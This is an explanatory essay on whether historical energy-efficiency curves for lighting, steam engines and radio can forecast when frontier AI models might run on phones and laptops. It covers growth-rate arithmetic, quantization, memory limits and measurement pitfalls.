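# What past energy-efficiency curves imply for when frontier AI could run on small devices

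## The question and the units it is measured in

An energy-efficiency curve records over time how much energy or hardware a technology needs to deliver one unit of a fixed service, such as an hour of light at a given brightness or a completed calculation. Many technologies were at first large and power-hungry, and engineers later made small devices that provide the same service. For example, the first electronic computers filled rooms, and a battery-powered phone now does far more arithmetic.

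The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 run in data centres, warehouses full of specialised chips. One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a countertop microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. If AI shrinks as older technologies did, what those data centres do now will eventually run on a small device, meaning a phone or an ordinary laptop with roughly 8 to 16 GB of memory. The question is how soon that could happen, and how much the older technologies' efficiency curves can help forecast it.

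### Past cases as a base rate

A forecaster can take the inside view, studying the case at hand (its engineers, budget and recent progress), or the outside view, setting those details aside and asking how similar cases turned out. Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view, which Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in three steps in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The forecaster first chooses a class of past cases that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough that the cases are truly comparable. The forecaster then collects their outcomes into a probability distribution. Finally, the forecaster places the new case in that distribution, starting from the typical outcome and moving away from it only for good reasons.

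Flyvbjerg retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they needed 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then estimated from memory that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued and finished eight years later.

The 40% matter here as much as the seven years, because a list of only the technologies that shrank leaves out the failures. Duraisamy (2026), in *Ode to relentless engineering*, argues from supercomputers, batteries and solar power that engineers will make AI cheap, but concedes "some sampling bias" in the choice, since other promising technologies never scaled. Duraisamy replies that AI has improved by a factor of 100 in two to three years and that the field is young. That may be good evidence, but it is inside-view evidence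 and doesn't correct the bias in the reference class. Flyvbjerg admits two weaknesses of the method, and both apply to AI. A reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes.

### What an AI model consists of

Frontier AI systems are mostly large language models, which produce text or computer code one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Training is the computation that finds good values for these numbers. Inference is the computation that uses them to answer a request, and it is the only part a phone would have to do. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26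 arithmetic operations and an ordinary chatbot reply takes around 10^14, so one training run takes as much arithmetic as about a trillion replies.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Developers used to push the frontier forward mainly by making models and training runs bigger. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more of the gains have come from further training after the first stage and from extra computation when the model is used. Reasoning systems, for example, write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The device running the model therefore has to do more computation, which is a problem for a phone.

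Most frontier developers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish theirs as open-weight models (the usual term, used in *Beyond the Binary*, 2026), which anyone can download, run and modify. People who want a strong model on a laptop today mostly rely on these releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them an average of four months behind the closed frontier as of May 2026, but that comparison includes models that need a server.

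A device has to hold a model's parameters in memory. The memory they take, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 GB, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports that models of this size already run on high-end phones. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits it would take 900 GB, more than a hundred times the memory of an 8 GB phone.

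Some models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the parameters for each token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, of which at most 20 billion are active for each token. The active parameters largely determine the energy and time per token, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. So this model can answer quickly on a top-end Apple computer with 128 GB of memory but cannot be loaded on a phone.

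### Energy, power, hardware and price

People who say that a technology has become "more efficient" may mean any of four things.

Energy per unit of capability is the energy used to produce one unit of useful output, in watt-hours or joules (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Power draw is the rate at which a machine uses energy while it runs, in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a fast machine with a high draw can use less energy per job than a slow one with a low draw. Hardware means the memory and computing speed the job requires. Price is what someone pays for the machine or for each unit of output.

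As a made-up example, a machine that translates documents comes in three versions. The last column shows the purchase price divided by 10,000 hours of use, excluding the cost of electricity.

| Version | Time per page | Power draw | Energy per page | Memory | Price of machine | Price per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 60 minutes | 1,000 W | 1,000 Wh | 100 GB | $50,000 | $5.00 |
| Fast cabinet | 1 minute | 2,000 W | 33 Wh | 100 GB | $80,000 | $0.13 |
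| Pocket | 20 minutes | 6 W | 2 Wh | 8 GB | $6,000 | $0.20 |

The fast cabinet uses a thirtieth of the cabinet's energy per page, but it draws twice the power, has the same memory and costs more. Despite its efficiency, nobody could have carried it around. The pocket version uses less energy per page, power and memory than the fast cabinet, but each page costs more. A curve of energy per page alone would show smooth progress across all three machines without showing which one fits in a pocket.

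Improvement in real AI hardware also depends on the unit of measurement. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, and over the same six years computation per dollar rose 17-fold, by Epoch AI's count. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran small models from 2023 to 2025 on chips from the same years and found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold while accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. The gains differ because the newer chips finished sooner, which reduces energy use but not power draw. Neither figure is strictly an efficiency curve, because capability was not fixed. Both include a 3.1-fold gain from the models, as the share of queries that a small model handled well enough rose from 23.2% to 71.3%. That gain reflects more queries answered, not less energy used on the same queries.

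A chip's computing speed alone can overstate how fast it runs a model. For every token, the chip must read the active parameters from memory, and Epoch AI notes that this traffic, rather than arithmetic, often limits inference. Apple's M4 Max, one of the chips in the Saad-Falcon tests, can read about 546 GB a second. A 4 GB model that uses all its parameters for each token therefore cannot produce much more than 136 tokens a second for one user on that chip, however fast the arithmetic is.

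The unit of capability needs as much care as the four quantities, because estimates of the energy used by "one AI query" can differ almost fiftyfold. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* cites about 29 Wh, more than enough to charge a phone fully, for one long query to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens.

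### Rates, doubling times and gaps

Let g be the factor by which an efficiency improves in a year. An improvement of 3% a year means g = 1.03, and a threefold improvement means g = 3. (Some authors quote the fall in cost instead. If energy per unit falls by 30% a year, g is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, not 1.3.) At a constant rate, efficiency after t years is g^t times its starting value. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

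doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

Now let G be the gap, the factor by which a job needs more than a device can offer. Setting g^t equal to G gives

years to close the gap = ln G / ln g

| Rate | g | Doubling time | Years to close a 10-fold gap | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 | 23.4 years | 78 | 156 | 234 |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 2 years | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
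| Threefold a year | 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

These rates are all plausible. The economic historian Roger Fouquet, in the Breakthrough Institute's *High-Efficiency Planet*, describes a 10,000-fold fall in the cost of lighting over 700 years, which averages 1.3% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has historically doubled about every two years. Threefold a year lies between the two Saad-Falcon results, which work out to 2.3-fold a year per watt and 4.2-fold a year per joule.

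If a phone battery holds 15 Wh and its owner would use a tenth of it for one answer, the energy gap for the 29 Wh query is 29 / 1.5, or about 19. By the formula, that gap closes in 2.7 years if efficiency triples every year, in 8.5 years if it doubles every two years, and in a century if it improves 3% a year. A forecaster who started from the 0.6 Wh reply would find no energy gap, so the choice of query affects the date as much as the choice of rate.

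Small errors in the rate matter too. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that their energy efficiency rises roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years, but these figures don't match. Efficiency doubles in 2.1 years at 40% a year, while doubling every 2.7 years takes only 29% a year. Closing a 100-fold gap takes 13.7 years at the faster rate and 17.9 at the slower. The overview's example, a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, works out to about 32% a year, closer to the slower rate.

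When two sources of progress act together, their factors multiply. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined improvement would be 4.2-fold a year, provided no gain is counted twice. Double counting is a real risk because Epoch AI credits part of the chips' progress to arithmetic with fewer bits, and quantization also relies on fewer bits.

Energy, power, memory and price also each have their own G and g, and a model is usable on a device only when the last gap has closed. If a job needs 20 times as much energy and 100 times as much memory as the device can supply, and both gaps shrink threefold a year, the energy gap closes after 2.7 years and the memory gap after 4.2, so the model can't run on the device until 4.2 years have passed.

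### A fixed level and a moving frontier

The gap formula can estimate when today's frontier level of AI will fit on a small device. That level is fixed, so any steady improvement will eventually reach it unless the gains run out first. The resulting date does not tell us whether small devices will ever match the frontier of their own day, because the frontier keeps moving. Better chips and methods help data centres as well as phones, and developers have used the efficiency gains to build larger models. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year, even as hardware became about 40% more efficient each year.

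A lag can therefore be short and still be permanent. If phones always stayed three years behind, they would reach each level of frontier performance three years late and never match the current frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests.

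That need not matter much to the phone's user. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point to the shift from mainframes to personal computers, which happened once personal computers could meet their users' needs on the power available to them, even though they were still slower than mainframes.

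## Measuring an efficiency curve: lighting and steam engines

A forecaster who borrows a rate of improvement from an older technology should know how it was calculated, because the same history can yield 1% or 12% a year depending on a few choices. Lighting illustrates these choices well because its records span centuries and people have always wanted roughly the same thing from it.

To measure an efficiency curve, an analyst has to define the service, decide which parts of the system to include when counting energy, and choose whether to track the best device on sale or the typical one in use. They then pick a start date, fit a rate, and check whether that rate held throughout.

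### Defining the service and measuring it

The standard lighting series comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who was interested in inflation. Price statistics track goods, such as candles and later bulbs, and have trouble comparing them. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus avoided this problem by tracking a single service, lighting.

His unit is the lumen-hour, which is one lumen of light for one hour. A lumen measures visible light, weighted by how strongly the human eye responds to each colour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Tsao, Waide and Saunders (*The World's Appetite for Light*, 2008) think lighting suits this kind of study unusually well, because the output of transport or heating is harder to define precisely.

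Nordhaus tested the oldest lights himself. He burned 9 kg of wood, which lasted three hours, and measured the light with a Minolta light meter. Then he bought a Roman oil lamp and burned sesame oil in it. An eggcup of oil lasted all day and burned more brightly than the fire.

Dividing the light by the rate at which the fuel releases energy gives the efficacy, the lighting trade's word for lumens per watt. If firewood holds about 4 kWh per kilogram, the fire released 36 kWh in three hours, a rate of 12,000 watts. Nordhaus's figure for an open fire, 0.00235 lumens per watt, then implies about 28 lumens, or the light of two candles. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives the rest of his series:

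| Light source | Date | Lumens per watt | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fire | prehistory | 0.00235 | – |
| Sesame-oil lamp | antiquity | 0.06 | 25-fold |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 18th century | 0.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Whale-oil lamp | – | 0.13 | 1.3-fold |
| Early town gas lamp | 19th century | 0.25 | 1.8-fold |
| Electric filament bulb | 1883 | 2.6 | 11-fold |
| Electric filament bulb | 1990 | 14.2 | 5.4-fold |
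| Compact fluorescent bulb | 1992 | 68.3 | 4.8-fold |

### Drawing the boundary

The open fire also warmed people, cooked their food and kept animals away. Its efficiency is calculated as if all the wood were burned for light, so the fire looks more wasteful than it was for the people who used it.

Comparing the gas lamp with the filament bulb raises a bigger problem. The gas lamp's watts are heat from burning fuel, while the bulb's are electricity, which took considerably more fuel energy to generate. Tsao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the bulb's efficiency by 0.316, the share of the fuel's energy that a modern grid delivers to the user. This gives the 1883 bulb 0.82 lumens per watt of fuel and cuts its lead over the gas lamp from 11-fold to 3.3-fold. But power stations in 1883 were much less efficient than modern ones. If they delivered a tenth of their fuel's energy (an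 assumed figure), the bulb gave 0.26 lumens per watt of fuel, about the same as the gas lamp.

The boundary matters just as much for light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Pattison, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a report for the US Department of Energy, put a good white LED package (the chip with its coating and housing) at about 185 lumens per watt under standard test conditions, and the household bulb they chose as representative at 81. The difference comes from the bulb's warmer colour, from losses in the power supply, heat and optics, and from makers who save money by fitting fewer LEDs and running them harder. They also report that well under 1% of the light that fittings give off reaches anyone's eye. A curve could reasonably track the package, the bulb or the light that people see, but one that starts with one and ends with another doesn't measure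 progress in any of them. The same problem applies to AI chips, because an efficiency figure may or may not include the memory, the cooling and the rest of the machine.

### Best device or typical device

Nordhaus's compact fluorescent bulb produced 68 lumens per watt, more than the roughly 50 that the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives for the type in *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026). The most recent official LED figures, from the same publication, are close to 100 lumens per watt for the average LED on sale and 230 for the best.

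Efficiency improved by 3.6% a year from the 68 lumens per watt of 1992 to the best LED of 2026. Using the average 2026 LED instead gives 1.1% a year, but this is a mistake because it compares a good old lamp with an ordinary new one. The mistake is easy to make when the numbers come from different sources.

The best-available curve is the relevant one for estimating when a phone could first run today's frontier AI, because it shows when something first becomes possible. Typical devices can trail the best by a very long time. Tsao and colleagues estimate that in 1999 two billion people without grid electricity still relied largely on kerosene lamps, which were about as efficient as Britain's lighting in the 1850s. Even in rich markets, the most efficient products are rare. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025) shows that in November 2025 only 1%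 of the light sources on the European Union's product register exceeded 210 lumens per watt, while more than half fell below 110.

### Fitting a rate: the bulb or the light?

With two measurements E₁ and E₂ taken t years apart, the yearly improvement factor is

g = (E₂ / E₁)^(1/t)

For the filament bulb, which went from 2.6 to 14.2 lumens per watt between 1883 and 1990, that is (14.2 / 2.6)^(1/107), or 1.016. The bulb improved by 1.6% a year. (With many data points, analysts usually plot the logarithm of efficacy against time, where steady growth makes a straight line, and fit the line that lies closest to all of them. The two-point formula puts all the weight on the first and last measurements.)

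Electric light as a whole did better than the filament bulb, because people could switch to a different kind of lamp.

| What the curve follows | Period | Total gain | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filament bulb | 1883–1990 | 5.4-fold | 1.6% | 44 years |
| Electric light, including the fluorescent bulb | 1883–1992 | 26-fold | 3.0% | 23 years |
| Electric light, including the best LED | 1883–2026 | 88-fold | 3.2% | 22 years |
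| White LED package | 15 years to about 2021 | 5.7-fold | 12% | 6 years |

Pattison and colleagues report a rise from around 35 to over 200 lumens per watt, which the LED row uses. Under fixed test conditions, they find a rise from about 85 to 185 in a decade, or 8% a year, so some of the row's 12% annual rise probably reflects more favorable operating conditions.

In 1990, the filament bulb had a century of steady efficiency data. Extrapolating its 1.6% annual improvement to 2026 gives 25 lumens per watt. The average LED on sale now produces four times that, and the best produces nine times. The filament curve was accurate for filament bulbs, but extrapolating it underestimates the efficiency of lighting today because people switched to other technologies.

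AI forecasts hold a capability fixed and let the chips and model designs change, so the 3% curve is the closer analogue. But it averages over a series of device replacements that we know about only because they happened, including the LED, which nobody in 1883 could have predicted. Extending the curve assumes that another replacement will arrive when the current device reaches its efficiency limit.

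### The start date and the breaks

In a radio interview that aired on WFDD, Nordhaus described improvements in lighting from Babylonian times to about 1800 as very modest, followed by an enormous change of pace. The British data that Tsao and colleagues compiled, largely from earlier work by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, fit that description. The data cover average lighting in use, not the best available, and treat all the energy as if it had come from the grid.

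| Period | Lumens per watt, start to end | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750 | 0.085 to 0.092 | 0.2% |
| 1750–1800 | 0.092 to 0.111 | 0.4% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.111 to 0.475 | 3.0% |
| 1850–1900 | 0.475 to 0.759 | 0.9% |
| 1900–1950 | 0.759 to 11.6 | 5.6% |
| 1950–2000 | 11.6 to 53.5 | 3.1% |

Lighting efficiency improved by an average of 2.2% a year over the full three centuries and 3.1% a year from 1800 onward. No half-century in the table had a rate of 2.2%. The 3.1% rate fits 1800–1850 and 1950–2000 well, but progress was much slower between 1850 and 1900 and much faster between 1900 and 1950. The fast periods were those when Britain changed its kind of lamp, from candles to gas and kerosene before 1850 and then to electric bulbs after 1900. A forecaster in 1900 who extrapolated from the previous fifty years would have predicted about 1% a year, just before the fastest improvement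 in the series.

These rates are less certain than they look in the table. Tsao and colleagues warn that the historical figures depend on guesses about which lamps people were using. They also replaced Fouquet and Pearson's figure of 25 lumens per watt for 2000 with 54, because the original seemed to give filament bulbs too much weight. The correction is reasonable, but without it the rate in the last row would be 1.5% a year instead of 3.1%. They also apply one modern grid factor to every year, which overstates the efficiency of electric light in 1950, when power stations wasted more fuel.

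### Why price is a poor substitute for energy

Nordhaus also calculated how long a person had to work to pay for light, and people tend to quote this part of his study. He estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours took 58 hours of labour in the Stone Age, 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours in 1992. Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018) republishes the labour series from 1800 to 1992, so the best-known curve of lighting progress contains no modern LED lamps.

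From 1800 to 1992, the labour price of light fell 45,000-fold, or 5.7% a year. Energy per lumen-hour fell about 680-fold, or 3.5% a year, between the spermaceti candle and the compact fluorescent bulb, which are a fair match for those two dates. The price series therefore overstates the energy gain by a factor of about 66.

In Britain, the rest came from cheaper energy and higher incomes. Between 1700 and 2000 the inflation-adjusted price of light fell about 14,000-fold. Lamps became 630 times as efficient, and the energy they used became 26 times cheaper. Together these would have cut the price about 16,000-fold, but lamps and fittings make up a larger share of the cost today. Income per person rose 16-fold, so the price measured in hours of work fell even further.

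Efficiency can improve without lowering the price. From 1700 to 1750, British lighting became 8% more efficient, but fuel became 8% more expensive, so light cost as much as before.

The distinction matters for small devices because a battery holds a fixed number of watt-hours, and cheaper electricity does not make it last longer. To treat the falling price of AI as a measure of its falling energy use, one would have to show that cheaper power, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins did not cause the price to fall.

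### Steam engines

The efficiency of steam engines can be measured in the same way, with mechanical work as the service. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, and their owners tracked performance with a measure called duty. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) defines duty as the pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. If coal holds about 30 megajoules per kilogram, each million units of duty corresponds to an efficiency of roughly 0.12%.

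Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of its fuel's energy into work, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. It wasted most of the coal by heating and cooling its cylinder on every stroke. John Smeaton varied the parts of a small model one at a time to find the best proportions, and in 1772 he built a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9.45 million, or an efficiency of about 1.1%. Efficiency therefore grew 1.3% a year over the first sixty years.

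James Watt patented a separate condenser in 1769, so steam no longer had to cool inside the cylinder. His engines reached a duty of 18 million at first and 26 million later, or efficiencies of 2% to 3%.

| Span | Best efficiency | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen to Watt, 1712–1777 | 0.5% to 2.5% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Watt to the best steam engines, 1777–1910 | 2.5% to 25% | 1.7% | 40 years |
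| Steam engines to combined-cycle plant, 1910–2020 | 25% to 60% | 0.8% | 87 years |
| Whole span, 1712–2020 | 0.5% to 60% | 1.6% | 45 years |

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the leftover heat to raise steam for a second one. The efficiencies come from Visualizing Energy, with 1910 standing for "the early 20th century", 2020 for modern plants and 1777 for the year in which Watt's firm began building engines in Cornwall. (Visualizing Energy dates Watt's improvement to 1879, evidently a slip. Anyone who copied the date would get 1.0% a year for the first row instead of 2.5%.)

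*The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) calls the step from Newcomen's engine to Watt's a massive leap and the later gains less dramatic. Each later step was smaller, but together the later steps up to 1910 multiplied efficiency by ten, twice the gain from Newcomen to Watt.

For 25 years after Newcomen's steam engine appeared, and again after Watt's, the fuel use of working engines moved towards the ideal rate and away from it with no consistent trend. Steady progress came only afterwards. *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (Kitsikopoulos, 2017) bases this finding on 111 records of fuel use, compared with the ideal rates that two experts of the period had tabulated for engines of each size. The comparison measures how well engineers built and ran a given design, and it suggests that a new machine can be in use for a generation before its efficiency starts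 to rise. White LEDs, by contrast, improved fastest near the start.

For typical engines, *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* reports an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769 and 19.57 million for seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793. Taken at face value, that is a 3.5-fold gain in 24 years, or 5.4% a year. But Newcastle sat on a coalfield, where fuel was so cheap that saving it hardly mattered, while the tin and copper mines of Cornwall had to ship their coal from Wales. The treatise also credits Smeaton with raising the average for Newcomen-type engines to about 10 million. From that baseline, Watt only doubled the duty, a gain of about 3% a year. Even the 1793 figure is doubtful, because no authentic report supports it and a committee that measured 23 engines in 1798, after a dispute, found a considerably lower average.

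The price of coal continued to shape the curve after Watt. Nuvolari describes how rival Cornish mines freely shared details of their engines, which led to a long series of small improvements to high-pressure pumping engines. By about 1850, high-pressure engines used about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, equivalent to a duty of 33 million. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, find that other British regions were slow to adopt the Cornish design, although engineers widely discussed its fuel savings. So for several decades, the best engines and typical engines followed different efficiency curves.

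### Why both curves flatten

An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and has to release the rest to something colder. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in the 1820s that the two temperatures set a limit on the part that can become work. In modern form, with temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

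With steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, an engine's maximum efficiency is 1 − 293/373, or 21%. Newcomen's engine, at 0.5%, reached about a fortieth of that, so Smeaton and Watt had plenty of room to improve it without hotter steam. Later engineers needed hotter steam, which required higher pressures and stronger metals. At 800 °C the limit is 73%. According to an undated Leipzig University page, better turbine materials should allow temperatures above 800 °C and raise efficiency from 40% to 50%.

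No heat engine can exceed 100% efficiency at any temperature, so a plant at 60% can improve less than 1.7-fold. At the long-run improvement rate of 1.6% a year, it would reach that limit in 33 years.

Lighting efficiency also has a ceiling, because the lumen is defined by the eye's sensitivity to light. Pure green light near 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive, carries 683 lumens per watt. White light carries fewer because it includes red and blue, which the eye registers weakly. For a lamp that turned all its electricity into white light with good colour, National Academies Press gives 408 lumens per watt, and Pattison and colleagues use 414.

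The filament bulb of 1990 reached about 3% of that ceiling. The best LEDs of 2026 reach 56%, so no more than a 1.8-fold gain remains. At 3.2% a year, the average improvement in electric light since 1883, that gain would take about 19 years. At the LED's own rate of 12% a year, extended from its 2021 level, efficiency would exceed the ceiling in 2027.

Pattison and colleagues avoid this by fitting logistic curves, which rise almost exponentially at first and then level off at a maximum that the analyst sets in advance. They judge the practical limit to be about 250 lumens per watt for the usual design, in which a blue LED shines through a coating that converts part of its light to other colours. Their projection rises from 185 lumens per watt in 2020 to 228 in 2025, 246 in 2030 and 250 in 2050, so the yearly gain falls from 4% to 1.5% and then almost to zero. Lamps that mix separate coloured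 LEDs might eventually reach about 330, but green and amber LEDs are still inefficient, and in 2020 these lamps reached only 138.

The slowdown has probably begun. An earlier IEA page, *Targeting 100% LED lighting sales by 2025*, put the best commercial lamps at 210 lumens per watt in about 2022, and the rise to 230 since then is roughly 2% a year. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance also thinks LED progress is slowing, mostly for reasons other than physics. Governments cut research funding from about 2023, and some makers now give up efficiency for light they consider healthier or more pleasant. An efficiency curve can therefore level off well below its physical limit once the people paying for the improvement decide the device is good enough.

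## Radio

A radio link's efficiency is harder to measure than a lamp's because engineers can save energy at one end of the link by using more at the other, or by moving the ends closer together. They have redesigned the whole system several times since 1900, and after one of those redesigns efficiency improved about ten times faster than before.

### What sets the energy of a message

A transmitter turns only part of the electricity it uses into a radio signal. *10-milliwatt WSPR signal on 28 MHz heard in Ireland* (EI7GL, 2021) describes a homemade transmitter that puts out 10 milliwatts while drawing 85 milliamps from one rechargeable cell. At 1.2 volts, it uses about 100 milliwatts, so it is about 10% efficient.

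The antenna radiates some of that signal and can concentrate it in a chosen direction. This concentration is called antenna gain. An antenna much shorter than the radio wavelength radiates poorly. ARRL's *New Amateur VLF Transatlantic Record Set* (2021) reports a 50-character message that crossed the Atlantic from Newfoundland on 10 milliwatts of radiated power. The wavelength was 36 km and the antenna was about 10 metres high, so the transmitter must have supplied far more than 10 milliwatts.

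The signal then spreads out, so in open space, doubling the distance cuts the power that reaches the receiver to a quarter. Even over 2.5 metres, a simple antenna picks up only about one part in 100,000 of a 3-gigahertz signal, according to *How Energy-Efficient Can a Wireless Communication System Become?* (Björnson and Larsson, 2018). To cross an ocean, the signal also has to bounce off the ionosphere, a layer of charged gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs some frequencies heavily in daylight.

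Along with the signal, a receiver picks up radio noise from anything warm. Each hertz of bandwidth (the range of frequencies the receiver picks up) adds the same noise power, kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Lightning and the receiver's own electronics add more noise. Narrowing the band reduces the noise, but also reduces how many signal changes the band can carry per second.

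The last factor is coding, the way the sender represents the message. Radio amateurs use a system called WSPR (pronounced "whisper") to find out how far weak signals travel. *WSPRing Around the World* (Taylor and Walker, 2010) explains that each message holds a station's call sign, its rough location and its transmitter power. The software compresses these into 50 bits, then adds redundancy by spreading them over 162 transmitted symbols, so the receiver can rebuild the message even when noise has corrupted many of the symbols. The signal is 6 hertz wide, and a receiver can decode it when the noise in a 2,500-hertz speech channel is about 630 times stronger than the signal. Transmission is slow, with one message taking 110.6 seconds according to Wsprry Pi's *About WSPR*.

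### Shannon's limit

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how fast a noisy channel can carry information with almost no errors. If the received power is P, the bandwidth is B and the noise power per hertz is N₀, the maximum rate in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + P / (N₀B))

The received energy per bit is the power divided by the rate. Let s be the spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second that each hertz carries. Rearranging the formula gives

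minimum received energy per bit = N₀ × (2^s − 1) / s

The minimum received energy per bit falls towards N₀ ln 2 as s, the number of bits per second sent per hertz of bandwidth, falls towards zero. With only thermal noise, N₀ is kT, so the limit is kT ln 2, or about 2.8 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A link gets close to this limit by using a lot of bandwidth for few bits. The minimum is 1.4 times this limit at one bit per second per hertz, and 148 times at ten.

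The limit applies to energy that reaches the receiver, whatever code the sender uses. The energy the transmitter spends also depends on how much is lost on the way. The limit does not cover the circuits at either end or the number of bits a message needs. At the edge of a phone mast's range, where perhaps one part in 10^11 of the signal arrives, the transmitter must send at least about 0.28 billionths of a joule per bit. Björnson and Larsson hope that systems with realistic antennas can reach a few trillion bits per joule after including circuits, but they assume electronics far better than today's.

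WSPR's decoding threshold is about 13 times Shannon's minimum for the noise actually present. Better coding could therefore cut the energy needed for the same message by at most a factor of about 13. Larger savings would have to come from the transmitter, the antennas, the path or a quieter receiving site.

### Across the Atlantic in 1901 and 2009

In December 1901 a station at Poldhu in Cornwall repeatedly sent the three dots of the Morse letter S. Guglielmo Marconi listened for them in Newfoundland, 3,500 km away, on a wire hanging from a kite. The transmitter ran on 10 to 12 kilowatts, according to its designer, Ambrose Fleming, cited in Baker's *A History of the Marconi Company* (1971). The generator could supply 25 kilowatts, but the engineers ran it well below that, according to The Radio Constructor's *The Spanning of the Atlantic by Wireless Telegraphy* (1962). *Wide-band high frequency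 signals from Poldhu?* (MacKeand and Cross, 1995) estimates that about 1.8 kilowatts left the antenna as radio waves.

Calculating the energy per bit also requires a transmission speed. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, assume one bit per second for this experiment. The station could hardly have sent data much faster, since Belrose (1995) cites an estimate that its final stage may have made only two or three sparks a second. At one bit per second, 11 kilowatts works out to 11,000 joules per bit.

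Taylor and Walker report that a 100-milliwatt WSPR station in the north-eastern United States reached Western Australia on most days in the spring of 2009. Holm's *The ultimate WSPR spot* reports that 100 milliwatts also regularly crosses the Atlantic, a much shorter distance. A WSPR transmission lasts 110.6 seconds, so at 100 milliwatts it uses 11 joules, or 0.22 joules for each of its 50 bits.

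| Energy counted | Poldhu, joules per bit | WSPR, joules per bit | Gain | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal | 1,800 | 0.22 | 8,100-fold | 8.7% |
| Electricity for the transmitter | 11,000 | 2.2 | 5,000-fold | 8.2% |
| Electricity for the transmitter and the receiving computer | 11,000 | 46 | 240-fold | 5.2% |
| Radio signal, extreme WSPR case (2020) | 1,800 | 0.00011 | 16-million-fold | 15% |

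The second row is for a WSPR transmitter with 10% efficiency, the same as the homemade set above. The third adds a computer that draws an assumed 20 watts for the length of the message. The last uses a test by the Welsh amateur MW1CFN (2020), who transmitted at 50 microwatts from a beach. Stations with Canary Islands and US call signs logged the signal. The best and worst rates in the table differ by a factor of three, although every row starts from the same station on the same day.

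The two cases also differ in how much information was received. Marconi already knew which letter to expect, so he learned only that the signal had arrived. Poldhu transmitted for four hours that afternoon, and Marconi noted signals at three moments. If the whole session delivered one bit, that bit took about 160 million joules. A WSPR receiver recovers 50 bits that were not known in advance.

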